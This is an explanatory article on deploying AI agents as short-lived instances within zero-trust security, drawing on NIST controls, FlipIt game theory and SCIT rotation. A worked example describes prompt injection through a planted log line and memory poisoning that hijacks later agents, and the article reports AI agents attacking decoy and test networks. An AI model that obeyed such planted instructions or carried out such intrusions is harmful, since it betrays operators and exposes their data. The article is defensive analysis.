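# Ephemeral deployment of AI components in zero-trust architectures

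## What are ephemeral deployment and zero trust?

Ephemeral deployment means creating a piece of software for one task, one session or a short fixed time, and then destroying it. Zero trust is a security design that assumes an attacker may already be inside the network. The system therefore decides each access request afresh, regardless of where the user, device or program is located or whether it was approved before. The two ideas developed separately, but engineers now combine them to protect AI systems, especially AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads information, chooses an action, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and repeats until it finishes the task.

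Ephemeral deployment limits how long an attacker can use a program they have taken over. That could be a year if the program runs all year, but it is at most seventeen minutes if the program exists for only that long. How much this helps depends on what the attacker can steal or leave behind in that time, which in turn depends on what the AI system consists of.

### One agent, from start to finish

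Suppose an online shop's payment server starts returning errors. An alert reaches the control plane, the set of long-lived services that create, authorise, monitor and destroy the other parts of the system. The control plane starts an agent to find the fault.

The control plane creates a microVM to run the agent. A microVM is a small virtual machine that has its own operating-system kernel and starts quickly enough to serve a single task. It acts as the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment for its code and tools. The cold start is the delay before a new agent can do useful work.

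The control plane next checks an attestation, which is signed evidence of the code and hardware the agent is running on. It then issues a workload identity, a cryptographic identity for a running program instead of a person. The agent uses this identity to get a credential for this one server's logs and configuration that lasts thirty minutes. The common alternative is a standing credential, a key or token that stays valid even when no task is under way.

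The agent's context, the text the language model has before it during the run, starts with the instructions and the alert. The agent adds notes that earlier agents left for later ones in persistent memory, including one about this server running out of disk space in March. It sends all of this to a model server, a separate, long-running program that holds the model weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. The model server also keeps a KV cache of intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the same text at every step. The agent reads some log lines, checks the disk and finds that a backup job has filled it. It reports this to the engineer on call and saves a note to persistent memory. At 2:17 the control plane revokes the credential and deletes the microVM along with its disk.

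An AI component is any separately deployable part of this system (the agent's runtime, the sandbox, the memory store, the model server). An instance is one running copy of a component, and its lifetime is the time from its creation to its destruction. The agent's instance had a lifetime of seventeen minutes, while the model server and the memory store were running before the fault and are still running.

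An attacker could reach this agent through the server log. Web servers commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so a stranger can get text into the log by requesting a page that does not exist. At 2:06 the agent reads a line planted this way, and it contains instructions. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. If it works, the attacker is directing a program with a genuine identity and a valid credential. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) study this "hijacked authorized agent" on scientific supercomputers. Authentication and authorisation both succeed there because the agent's identity and permissions are real, and stolen data can leave inside the ordinary encrypted traffic between the agent and its language model.

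The agents that Li and colleagues describe inherit access to everything their user can reach, across all of that user's projects, whereas the shop's agent can read only one server. This benefit comes from narrow access and doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. The agent's short life also limits dwell time, which is how long an attacker keeps control after a compromise. Here that is eleven minutes, from 2:06 to 2:17. The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can reach and use a single instance or credential. It is the full seventeen minutes for the instance, and would be thirty for the credential if the control plane failed to revoke it.

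Those figures cover the agent's runtime and its key, but an attacker might also target other things. The lifetimes below are rough illustrations of common practice, not measurements.

| Part of the system | What an attacker could do with it | Typical lifetime | Does it outlive the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code (agent runtime and sandbox) | Run commands, call tools, probe the network | Minutes to hours for a per-task instance; weeks or months for an ordinary server | No |
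| Context | Read the documents and secrets in it; steer the rest of the run | One run, so minutes to hours | Not in the agent, though logs and the KV cache may hold copies |
| Persistent memory | Read old notes; plant new ones for later agents | Months, or until someone deletes it | Yes |
| Credentials | Open whatever they open, often from another machine | Minutes to an hour for one task; months or years for standing credentials | Only if they neither expire nor get revoked |
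| Model weights | Copy the model and keep it; alter it and affect every agent that uses it | Months, until a new version replaces them | Yes |

An attack can survive in persistent memory after the microVM is deleted. Suppose the hijacked agent saves an instruction for later agents to run a certain script before any disk check. The next agent reads it and runs the script, and the attacker regains access without having to break in again. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Deleting the microVM also doesn't recover anything the attacker copied out before 2:17.

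### From trusted networks to zero trust

Zero trust began as a criticism of how office networks were secured. The term dates to 2010, according to *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), a retrospective from ISC2, a professional association for security specialists. In *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, criticised the long-standing motto that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. He objected that anyone who got through the shell could then move freely inside the network.

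His main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the big American credit bureaus. Cummings had the clients' passwords and subscription codes. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report, and he set up a laptop that downloaded them automatically. He left the job in 2000, but the downloads continued until 2002, when Ford Motor Credit, a customer of one of the bureaus, noticed something wrong with its bills. By then the ring had stolen about 30,000 identities.

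From cases like this Kindervag drew four objections to the way companies defended their networks:

- Firewalls came with one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", as if someone could tell which traffic belonged where.
- Security teams recited "trust but verify", and then trusted a great deal and verified very little.
- Malicious insiders often hold positions of trust.
- Trust is the wrong idea for network packets altogether, since a packet carries only an assertion about who sent it.

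He proposed that companies secure every resource regardless of where a request comes from, give each user only the access their job requires, and inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic.

Kindervag tells the Cummings story as a warning about insiders, but it is equally about access that continued after it was no longer needed. If the passwords and codes had stopped working when Cummings left, the scheme would presumably have ended in 2000. Kindervag does not draw that lesson, and his remedies restrict who can access what without limiting how long the access lasts.

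The argument appeared earlier in, among other places, a US defence project called "black core" and the work of the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 was already publicising the case against relying on a network's edge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned it into an architecture in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised".

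That last phrase expresses the principle that security engineers call "assume breach". An organisation that assumes breach treats its own network as no safer than public Wi-Fi. It designs its systems as though an intruder were already inside, even if it doesn't believe one is. This changes the engineering problem from keeping attackers out to limiting what they can do from whichever part of the network they already control.

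NIST's architecture has three core parts, all of which are involved when the shop's agent requests the payment server's logs. The policy enforcement point, a gate in front of the logs, receives the request and passes it to the policy administrator, which works with the policy engine. The policy engine decides whether to grant access by weighing the organisation's rules and outside information, such as whether the requesting machine has known vulnerabilities, and records the result. If access is granted, the policy administrator generates a credential for the session and tells the enforcement point to open the connection. The enforcement point then monitors the connection and closes it if the policy engine withdraws its approval.

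Rose and colleagues group the engine and the administrator together as the policy decision point. These parts communicate over a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries the logs themselves. (NIST's "control plane" is narrower than the everyday engineering sense, which also takes in the services that create and destroy instances.)

Even this design involves some trust. Rose and colleagues call the area beyond the gate an implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport, which treats all passengers as equally safe once they have cleared security. A zero-trust designer tries to shrink that zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. For the shop, that means putting a check in front of one server's logs instead of at the edge of the data centre.

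SP 800-207 is an abstract model, but NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example implementations from commercial products. The model has seven tenets. One requires access to be granted session by session, but none requires the program that holds the access to be short-lived. An agent that had been running for a year could satisfy all seven, provided the system kept checking it.

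### Non-persistence

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards for organisations to select from and adapt, includes a limit on the program itself, called non-persistence. This control, SI-14, calls for components and services that start in a known state and terminate either at the end of a session or at regular intervals. The organisation decides which components the control covers and how often they terminate.

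NIST says to refresh often enough to stop an attack from spreading or achieving its purpose, but not so often that the system becomes unstable. It does not specify an interval. These limits might allow a wide range of intervals for a payment server, but they may not allow any for an agent that can read a customer database in a few seconds.

The control is meant to counter the advanced persistent threat, a skilled and well-resourced attacker who picks a target and keeps at it. NIST assumes that over a long enough period, some percentage of such an attacker's attempts will succeed. A component that exists only briefly gives the attacker less time to find a weakness and finish exploiting it. It is also deleted whether or not anyone notices a compromise. At the shop, no one spotted the planted log line, but the control plane still deleted the microVM at 2:17. This seems the best argument for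 non-persistence, because detection is often the hard part. However, the entry for SI-14 cites no study and gives no figure for how many attacks a refresh would stop.

Three optional enhancements extend the control, and each closes a gap that the basic version leaves.

*Refresh from trusted sources* concerns what a new instance is built from. NIST suggests write-once, read-only media or offline secure storage. The shop's control plane builds every agent from a stored image, so an attacker who alters that image controls every new agent from the moment it starts. Short lifetimes don't help in that case, because each replacement is built from the same altered image.

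*Non-persistent information* applies the same treatment to data. The organisation refreshes information at intervals or generates it on demand, and deletes it when it is no longer needed. NIST reasons that retained data is a target, and that leftover details about a system help an intruder scout it and move through it. In an AI system, this would cover the context, the KV cache and persistent memory. The shop's agent does not meet this standard because it keeps its notes.

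*Non-persistent connectivity* applies the same principle to links between systems. Connections open on demand and close when a request completes or after a period of non-use, because a permanently open connection gives an intruder a path to something more valuable. The agent's connection to the logs is non-persistent if it closes when the task ends.

A second NIST publication, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (SP 800-160 Volume 2; Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), lists fourteen techniques for keeping a system useful while it is under attack or failing. One of them is non-persistence: "Generate and retain resources as needed or for a limited time." "Resources" covers more than the components and services in SI-14, and the technique applies to accidents as well as attacks. Ross and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing exposure, curtailing an intruder's advance and "potentially"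 removing malware. "Potentially" is accurate, because malicious content can survive in a memory store or a stored image.

They also chart how the techniques affect one another. Non-persistence can conflict with two others, continuously monitoring and analysing a system's behaviour and keeping a current picture of its condition. Investigators cannot examine a machine that no longer exists, and a picture of the system goes out of date quickly when its parts come and go by the minute.

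NIST wrote both texts before language-model agents were in common use, and it is still adapting the catalogue. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to produce overlays, which are versions of the controls fitted to particular kinds of AI system. (The name follows a September 2026 executive order that has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The planned overlays include one for single agents and one for groups of agents. In late October 2026 the only overlay draft available was an annotated outline for predictive AI, so an agency that wants to apply SI-14 to an AI agent has no overlay to follow yet.

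### Ephemeral, stateless, rotated, self-destructing

These words describe different properties, although writers on the subject often use them interchangeably. A component can have one property without the others.

"Ephemeral" only means short-lived. The shop's agent is ephemeral, but it accumulates information for all seventeen minutes it runs, including the attacker's line from 2:06.

A stateless component keeps nothing between requests, but it may run for a year. If an attacker changes its code in January, the changed code can still be answering requests in December. Statelessness protects against one user's data leaking into another user's session. A short lifetime does not guarantee that protection, because an instance that runs for ten minutes can serve a hundred people.

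Rotation means replacement on a schedule. A company that changes a password every ninety days limits how long a stolen copy works, but the password is still a standing credential because a valid one always exists, even when no task needs it. Similarly, a server that the operator wipes and reinstalls each night counts as non-persistent under SI-14, but an attacker can still reach it at any hour, whereas the shop's agent does not exist until something breaks.

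A self-destructing component terminates itself when a condition is met, such as a set date passing or the component detecting tampering. The control plane instead destroys the shop's agent from outside. This difference is important under "assume breach" because an attacker who controls a component may be able to switch off its self-destruct routine.

### The "ephemeral LLM" as a zero-trust category

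*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) is a survey that ties these properties to zero trust for large language models (LLMs). It covers groups of LLMs that cooperate on vehicles, roadside equipment and other devices outside the big data centres, and it takes its architecture from SP 800-207. In its worked example, about self-driving cars, LLMs in the cloud act as the policy engine. This choice is questionable because it gives the kind of component that prompt injection can subvert control of access decisions.

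The survey sorts existing research into families of zero-trust mechanisms, including "Stateless and Ephemeral LLM Management", which Liu and colleagues present as an embodiment of "assume breach". Cooperating models often share memory that builds up across requests. A malicious input can contaminate this memory and affect later requests, or extract what earlier requests left there. Continuing to use the memory means trusting it over time, which zero trust rules out. Liu and colleagues therefore favour isolated, disposable model instances with no lasting state.

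This reasoning is coherent, and it extends "assume breach" from networks to what a model server or an agent retains. However, the works grouped under the heading differ in kind. The stateless group includes PagedAttention, a technique for managing a model server's memory that, according to the survey, isolates requests from one another. The ephemeral group includes serverless platforms, where a cloud provider starts a program on demand and stops it afterwards, and "self-destructing models", which, according to the survey, lose performance when someone adapts them for harmful tasks. Such a model has a condition attached to its use but no set lifetime, so it could run for years. The confusion starts with the definition, because Liu and colleagues describe ephemeral LLMs as instances that "automatically self-destruct after predetermined conditions are met", which combines two of the four properties.

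The survey classifies other people's work and does not test the defence. Liu and colleagues did not compare the damage from attacks on long-lived and short-lived deployments. Their table comparing zero trust with older perimeter defences is also based on judgement rather than measurement. It rates zero trust as more comprehensive, but expensive to operate and extremely complex to implement.

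## Why would a shorter life reduce exposure, and how short must it be?

NIST lets each organisation choose its refresh interval, and a short calculation shows the effect of that choice. Suppose a service runs as a series of instances, each of which starts clean, runs for a time T and is then replaced. Suppose also that successful attacks occur at random, at an average rate r, and that an attacker who gets in controls the instance until the control plane destroys it.

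The probability that an instance is still clean at age t is e^(−rt). Summing this over the instance's whole life gives the average time it stays clean, (1 − e^(−rT))/r. Dividing by T turns that into a share of the lifetime, and the attacker has whatever is left:

attacker's share of the time = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

When rT is small, most instances reach the end of their lifetimes without being compromised. A fraction of about rT are compromised, on average halfway through their lifetimes, so the attacker's share is close to rT/2. In this range, halving the lifetime roughly halves that share.

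The table gives the results for a rate of one successful attack every 30 days. In the last column, the attacker needs 30 minutes of control to copy a database, so they must get in at least 30 minutes before the instance ends. If the theft takes time g, the chance of a completed theft from one instance is 1 − e^(−r(T − g)), or zero if T is no longer than g.

| Lifetime | Attacker's share of the time | Takeovers per 30 days | Average dwell time | Completed thefts per 30 days |
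|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% | 0.63 | 17.5 days | 0.63 |
| 1 day | 1.6% | 0.98 | 12 hours | 0.96 |
| 1 hour | 0.07% | 1.00 | 30 minutes | 0.50 |
| 30 minutes | 0.03% | 1.00 | 15 minutes | 0 |

Short lifetimes reduce only dwell time. The share of time an attacker controls the server falls steeply, but the number of takeovers rises. A second attack in the same month adds nothing if the server is already compromised, but it can cause another takeover if a fresh instance has replaced that server.

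This matters a lot if the attacker wants to steal something and leave. Replacing the server daily instead of monthly cuts the attacker's time in control more than twentyfold but increases completed thefts by half. Thefts start to fall only when the server's lifetime gets close to the time a theft takes.

An instance that exists only while there is work to do is also harder to hit by chance. If the shop's agent runs for seventeen minutes a day, an attack that arrives at a random moment will miss it about 99% of the time. That helps against someone scanning the network, but not against the line planted in the server log, which stays there until an agent reads it. The rate of prompt injection depends on how much poisoned text the agent reads, not on how many hours it runs.

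### Attacks that repeat

The formula assumes that breaking into one instance makes it no easier to break into the next. This is often false, because the control plane builds every instance from the same image, with the same flaws. An attacker who has found a way in can script the attack and run it on each replacement.

If the script takes 2 minutes and starts as soon as a new instance appears, the attacker controls each 60-minute instance for 58 minutes, or 97% of the time. With the same hourly replacement, the random attacker had control 0.07% of the time.

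The lifetime must be under 2 minutes to shut this attacker out. If 2 minutes is only an average, because the script sometimes succeeds sooner, the formula applies again with a much higher r. With a two-minute lifetime, the attacker then controls the component 37% of the time, and reducing that share to 10% requires a lifetime of about 26 seconds.

AI has also shortened the time it takes to find an initial way into a system. According to *Root Access in 11 Minutes* (IBTimes UK, 2026), Amazon reported that AI agents found a previously unknown flaw in medical imaging software in 11 minutes, then used it to gain full control of university servers. A fresh copy of that software would have had the same flaw, so short lifetimes do not replace patching. If an operator notices a break-in and rebuilds from the old image, the attacker has to start over but can use the same flaw again.

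### The attacker's time to goal

Whether a lifetime is short depends on what the attacker is trying to do and how long that takes. The security industry's usual measure is breakout time, the time an intruder needs to get from the first machine to a second. The security company CrowdStrike introduced it in 2018, when the average was 1 hour 58 minutes, according to Columbus (2026), *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*. Its competitor ReliaQuest also times exfiltration, the copying of data out of the network. ReliaQuest's fastest case in 2024 took 4 hours 29 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*.

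Some of the best evidence on attacks run by AI comes from decoys and test networks. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an attack on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) decoy server. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) reports how soon attackers find such decoys. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives times from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

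| Interval | Typical | Fastest | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI server goes online → first attack on its AI software (AWS decoys, 2026) | 107 minutes (median) | 87 seconds | 林 |
| First machine → second machine (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes (average) | 27 seconds | Columbus |
| First machine → second machine (ReliaQuest) | 34 minutes (average) | 4 minutes | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Entry → data theft (Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks) | not given | 72 minutes | Columbus |
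| Entry → data theft (ReliaQuest) | not given | 6 minutes | Infosecurity Magazine |
| AI agent's whole attack on one decoy (AWS) | one case | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Faisal |
| AI model takes over a hardened test network (AISI) | 15.4 hours (median) | 5 hours 18 minutes | Constantin |

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell faster detection and response, and they cover only the intrusions those companies saw. The averages also describe criminals' attacks on ordinary company networks, where machines run for months and an intruder has little reason to hurry. They are probably better evidence of what is possible than of what would happen to any one system. Still, several companies report the same trend, and the fastest thefts took minutes.

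The AWS decoy is the closest match to an AI component. It posed as a Model Context Protocol server, which connects language models to outside tools and data, and offered fake tools that appeared to hand out cloud credentials. The attacking agent picked the credential tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tested the credentials and opened a second connection, Faisal reports. The agent then set up scheduled jobs to stay in the system, and mapped storage and user accounts. It tried five ways of moving the test data, switching to another when one failed, according to 林.

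An attacker controlled the shop's hijacked agent for eleven minutes. Deleting its microVM at that point would have cut the attack short and removed the scheduled jobs, but the attacker would already have had the credentials for almost all of that time. Rebuilding a machine removes malware, but CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) classes 82% of its 2025 detections as malware-free.

AISI's test is at the slow end of the table because the target was a whole network. The institute spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the network had no deliberately planted way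 in. But the conditions favoured the attacker because the models' safeguards were off, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Rebuilding machines hourly stops a fifteen-hour attack only if the attacker's progress disappears with each instance, but an attacker can carry passwords, a map of the network and working exploits from one machine to the next. Running the same models against the same network with hourly rebuilds would directly measure how well this defence works.

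Short lifetimes look much better against a second kind of intrusion, one that lasts for days. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* documents an AI-run attack that made 56 requests to AWS in 141 milliseconds, yet the intrusion lasted 16 days and used eight identities in four accounts. ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026) likewise describes attackers dividing their efforts between four-minute sprints and "slow-burn persistence". No practical lifetime would have stopped the 141-millisecond burst, but a short one could have interrupted the 16-day intrusion, provided that the identities expired along with the machines.

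Automatic destruction also removes an intruder without waiting for people to respond. In September 2026 attackers used two previously unknown flaws to take over the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that the institute's mean time to detect was 19 minutes, but its first response took 19 hours and containment another nine. An hourly rebuild would have removed the intruders many times in that period, although they could have returned immediately through the same two flaws.

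### FlipIt: when is it worth breaking in again?

An attacker who can always come back may still decide that returning isn't worth the effort. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this decision as a game between a defender and an attacker who compete for one resource, such as a server or a password.

The defender and the attacker each have a button, and whoever pressed last controls the resource. Each press costs the defender k₀ or the attacker k₁, measured in units of time in control. Neither player sees the other press. A player finds out who had control only by pressing, and the press is wasted if that player already had it. A player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of pressing per unit of time. For a virtual machine, the defender's press is a rebuild from a clean image and the attacker's press is a break-in.

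In the simplest version, each player starts at a random moment and then presses at a fixed interval, δ₀ for the defender and δ₁ for the attacker.

- If the defender presses at least as often as the attacker, the chance that the attacker presses between two rebuilds is δ₀/δ₁. The press lands on average halfway through the interval, so the attacker's share of the time is δ₀/(2δ₁).
- If the attacker presses more often, the same argument with the roles reversed gives the defender a share of δ₁/(2δ₀), and the attacker has the rest.

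With hourly rebuilds and a break-in every 30 days, the attacker's share is 1/1,440, or 0.07%, which matches the earlier table. If the attacker breaks in every 2 minutes, it is about 98%. In the paper, van Dijk and colleagues also derive the exposure formula with the roles swapped, for a defender who rebuilds at random moments and an attacker who breaks in at fixed intervals.

How often each side should act depends on the cost of a rebuild, k₀, and the cost of a break-in, k₁. If a rebuild costs less than a break-in, there is an equilibrium, a pair of schedules that neither side can improve on alone. The defender rebuilds every 2k₁ units of time and the attacker breaks in every 2k₁²/k₀, so the attacker has control for a fraction k₀/(2k₁) of the time. When a rebuild costs a tenth as much as a break-in, for example, the attacker has control 5% of the time and spends exactly as much on break-ins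 as that control is worth.

If the defender rebuilds slightly faster, more often than every 2k₁, an attacker who can't see the rebuilds keeps control for less than k₁ per break-in on average. Break-ins then lose money on average, so the attacker does best to give up. An attacker who can tell when a rebuild happens breaks in immediately afterwards and keeps control for the whole interval, so the defender has to rebuild more often than every k₁ to deter them.

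In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply the formula, with dollar amounts, to the keys that protect a company's documents. They assume that one attack costs $10,000 and steals 10,000 keys, each worth $4 a year to the thief. The attack pays for itself after three months, so the company should change its keys slightly more often than every three months, at a cost of about $4 per key per year. If the attacker can't tell when the keys change, changing them every six months is enough. The dollar amounts are rough estimates, but the method works for any component whose replacement cost the operator knows.

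Virtual machines suit this strategy because, as Bowers and colleagues note, restoring one from an image takes a couple of minutes, whereas a physical machine needs a full wipe and reinstallation. MicroVMs have since made restoration even easier, though each restart sacrifices some speed and reliability. But AI also lowers the attacker's costs. If controlling AISI's test network were worth $100 an hour to a criminal, a $168 break-in would pay for itself in an hour and 41 minutes. The $168 covers finding a route, and using a known route again should cost much less.

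A more basic limit of the result is that the score in FlipIt grows with time in control. Van Dijk and colleagues intend the game for attackers who want lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". A spy who wants to read a company's mail for a year fits this description, but a thief who copies the customer database in six minutes doesn't, because the thief still has the data after the rebuild. Fast rebuilds can therefore make the spy give up, but they barely change the thief's incentives.

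#### Fixed or random intervals?

A fixed schedule is a poor choice against an attacker who can learn it, unless the rebuilds come fast enough to make the attacker give up. A password reset schedule, for example, is easy to learn. A thief who tries a stolen password and sees that it has stopped working knows when the owner changed it. If the company resets passwords every 90 days, the thief also knows the date of the next reset.

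Van Dijk and colleagues analyse the remedy of drawing each interval between rebuilds from an exponential distribution, which makes a rebuild equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. Knowing when the last rebuild happened therefore doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. They prove that the attacker's best reply is to break in at regular intervals or not at all, just as it would be without that information.

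However, random intervals can leave an attacker in control for longer, because an attack at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap between rebuilds than in a short one. If rebuilds come exactly every hour, an attacker who strikes rarely and at random gets 30 minutes of control per attack on average. With exponentially distributed intervals that average an hour, the attacker gets 60 minutes. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that fixed intervals with a random start beat every other way of drawing independent intervals at the same average rate, provided the attacker learns nothing about the schedule.

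The choice between exponential intervals and a fixed schedule therefore depends on what the attacker can observe and how the cost of rebuilding (k₀) compares with the cost of breaking in (k₁). If k₀ is less than about 85% of k₁, the defender can make even a well-informed attacker quit. By van Dijk and colleagues' formulas, exponential intervals and a fast fixed schedule then score about the same, 1 − k₀/k₁. Above that threshold, exponential intervals score higher.

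In their simulations, waiting a fixed time after each rebuild and then a random time worked better than either alone. Against a well-informed attacker, this raised the defender's score by 15% to 140% over purely exponential intervals, depending on the costs. When a break-in cost four times as much as a rebuild, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.86.

None of this scheduling protects the shop's agent from the planted log line. The line is there before the agent starts, so it compromises each new agent that reads it, and the attacker doesn't need to know when that agent started. In FlipIt's terms, the attacker retakes control right after every rebuild with no extra effort.

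Rebuilding doesn't remove people with legitimate access either. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds to FlipIt an insider who takes or leaks a fraction of whatever the defender controls. If the defender holds the resource 99% of the time and the insider takes a tenth of that, the loss is 9.9% of the total, and more frequent rebuilds would raise it slightly. A hijacked agent with valid permissions is in much the same position as that insider.

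### Servers that live for a minute

Researchers at George Mason University built a system of this kind well before anyone needed it for AI. Their system, Self-Cleansing Intrusion Tolerance (SCIT), rotates several virtual copies of a server. While some copies answer requests, the system takes others offline, kills them and reloads them from a clean image. Each copy has an "exposure time", after which it leaves service whether or not anyone suspects an intrusion. Nagarajan and Sood's *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface* illustrates one configuration in which five copies are online at any moment while three are being cleaned.

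Bangalore and Sood (2009) report in *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)* that SCIT reduced a web server's exposure time from several months to less than a minute, with little effect on response time in their load tests. If one attack succeeded at a random time every 30 days, the attacker would control a server with a one-minute lifetime about 0.001% of the time.

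There is less evidence about actual attacks. Nagarajan and Sood report an experiment with ready-made exploits for the Apache Tomcat web server, in which each rotation took 44 seconds. If a rotation interrupted the attacker's password guessing, the attacker needed another 166 seconds to find the new server and begin again. This delay stops the attack only if the next rotation comes before the attacker has caught up.

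Their main test used an exposure time of four hours and did not attack the server at all. Instead they counted open ports, running processes and other features that an intruder might use. The total grew from 1,537 on a clean Apache server to 1,565 after four hours and 1,699 after 32 days. So servers do accumulate openings as they run, and reloading them removes the extra ones. But the count treats every feature as equally dangerous, and over 90% of the features were there from the start. (Sood is also affiliated with SCIT Labs, which shares its name with the system.)

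SCIT suits servers that answer short, separate requests, such as web pages and address lookups, but not long transactions. If each copy lives for one minute, a ten-minute database update spans nine or ten rotations. The operator can let the copy live until the update finishes, which lengthens the exposure, or save the unfinished work elsewhere and load it into the next copy, which may also copy the attacker's changes. Most agent tasks have the same problem. The shop's agent needed seventeen minutes and kept its findings in its context, so a one-minute lifetime would have required copying that context, including the planted line, into each new instance.

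One form of SCIT counters repeated exploits by loading different software at each reset, such as Nginx after Apache, so that a script written for one web server fails on the other. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, show that this variety can backfire. In their model, an attacker must stay in the system for a set time, and so has to break in again after every reset, with some risk of detection each time. Variety makes the attacker wait for a vulnerable version to return, but it also raises the chance that at least one version is vulnerable.

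Using a few different versions can be worse for the defender than using one. If an eight-hour operation targets machines that reset hourly, and the attacker has a 10% chance of being able to exploit any one version and a 2% chance of detection per break-in, the attacker's calculated chance of success is 9% against one version, 27% against five and 2% against fifty.

The additional break-ins that come with short lifetimes also help the defender, though, because each one gives a good monitoring system another chance to catch the intruder. If variety plays no part and each break-in carries a 2% risk of detection, an attacker who must break in 16 times has a 72% chance of going unnoticed. Resets every five minutes over eight hours would require 96 break-ins, which lowers that chance to 14%.

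### Does changing the system keep attackers out?

SCIT's designers present it as a moving target defence, one of a family of techniques that keep changing a system so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight argue that these changes often add much less security than people expect. Their main example is address space randomisation, in which the operating system loads parts of a program at random places in memory, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails. The moving target version picks new random places repeatedly, for example by restarting the program.

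The objection is clearest for guessing attacks. Suppose there are N equally likely arrangements and the attacker tries them one at a time. If the arrangement stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs (N + 1)/2 attempts on average. If it changes after every attempt, wrong guesses rule nothing out, so each guess has a 1/N chance of being right and the average rises to N. Even constant change therefore less than doubles the attacker's work, and adding one random bit to a fixed arrangement would increase it by as much.

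Evans and colleagues cite an attack of this kind on the Apache web server, whose relevant memory could be arranged in 65,536 ways. The attack took 216 seconds on average to succeed. Constantly changing the arrangement would have roughly doubled that, to about seven minutes.

They find no benefit against two other classes of attack. Circumvention attacks don't depend on the feature that changes. For example, an attacker who smuggles database commands into a web form does not need to know where the program sits in memory. In deputy attacks, the attacker gets the program itself to apply the secret arrangement to the malicious input, so the attack works equally well after the arrangement changes.

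Prompt injection against a short-lived agent appears to be a circumvention attack. Each new instance has a new memory layout, network address and identity, but it runs the same model with the same instructions. Planted text that worked on the last agent will therefore probably work on the new one. Replacing the model on a schedule would help more if the new model responded differently to that text.

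The objection applies only partly to probing attacks, in which the attacker first makes the program leak its arrangement and then builds an exploit to match. Changing the arrangement between those steps defeats the attack, but because the attacker can automate the second step, the change must come within about two network round trips. Evans and colleagues think changing it that often would take too many resources for most services.

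They see shorter lifetimes as most promising against incremental attacks, in which the attacker discovers a secret piece by piece and needs all the pieces before the secret changes. Their example is a four-byte key that the attacker can guess one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so if the key stays fixed, 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses are always enough.

If the key changes after every 100 guesses, the attacker has about a 0.09% chance of finding all four bytes before each change. Reaching a 90% chance of success takes roughly 250,000 guesses. If the key changes after every four guesses, the attacker must get each byte right the first time, and reaching a 90% chance takes about 40 billion guesses. Evans and colleagues consider changing the key every 100 guesses ineffective, since a computer can make 250,000 guesses quickly. The benefit depends on changing the key many times during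 the attack.

An attacker is in a similar position if they have to learn an agent's tools, its internal addresses and a session secret through a series of requests to one instance, and those details change with each new instance. If the next instance has the same tools at the same addresses, the attacker keeps most of what they learned.

Evans and colleagues analyze only whether the attacker gets in, so their analysis does not cover the reduction in dwell time. A rebuild can end the attacker's control of an instance even if it makes breaking in almost no harder.

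## How is an agent's runtime built for one task and then destroyed?

A rebuild removes an attacker only if nothing they left behind reaches the new instance. That depends on what the control plane builds the new instance from, how thoroughly it deletes the old one, and how much of the agent was inside the old one.

### Moving the reasoning loop out of the sandbox

The shop's microVM holds the commands and code that the agent runs. It also holds the harness, the program that sends the context to the model, reads the reply and carries out any tool calls. Anthropic and Microsoft both started with this arrangement and later moved the harness out.

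Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives reliability and security as reasons for no longer running everything in one container. If the container failed, the whole session was lost, and engineers couldn't easily inspect a stuck container because it often held a user's data. Code written by the model also ran in the same container as credentials, so a planted instruction could expose them by getting the model to search the container. An attacker who got those credentials could start new sessions without the original restrictions.

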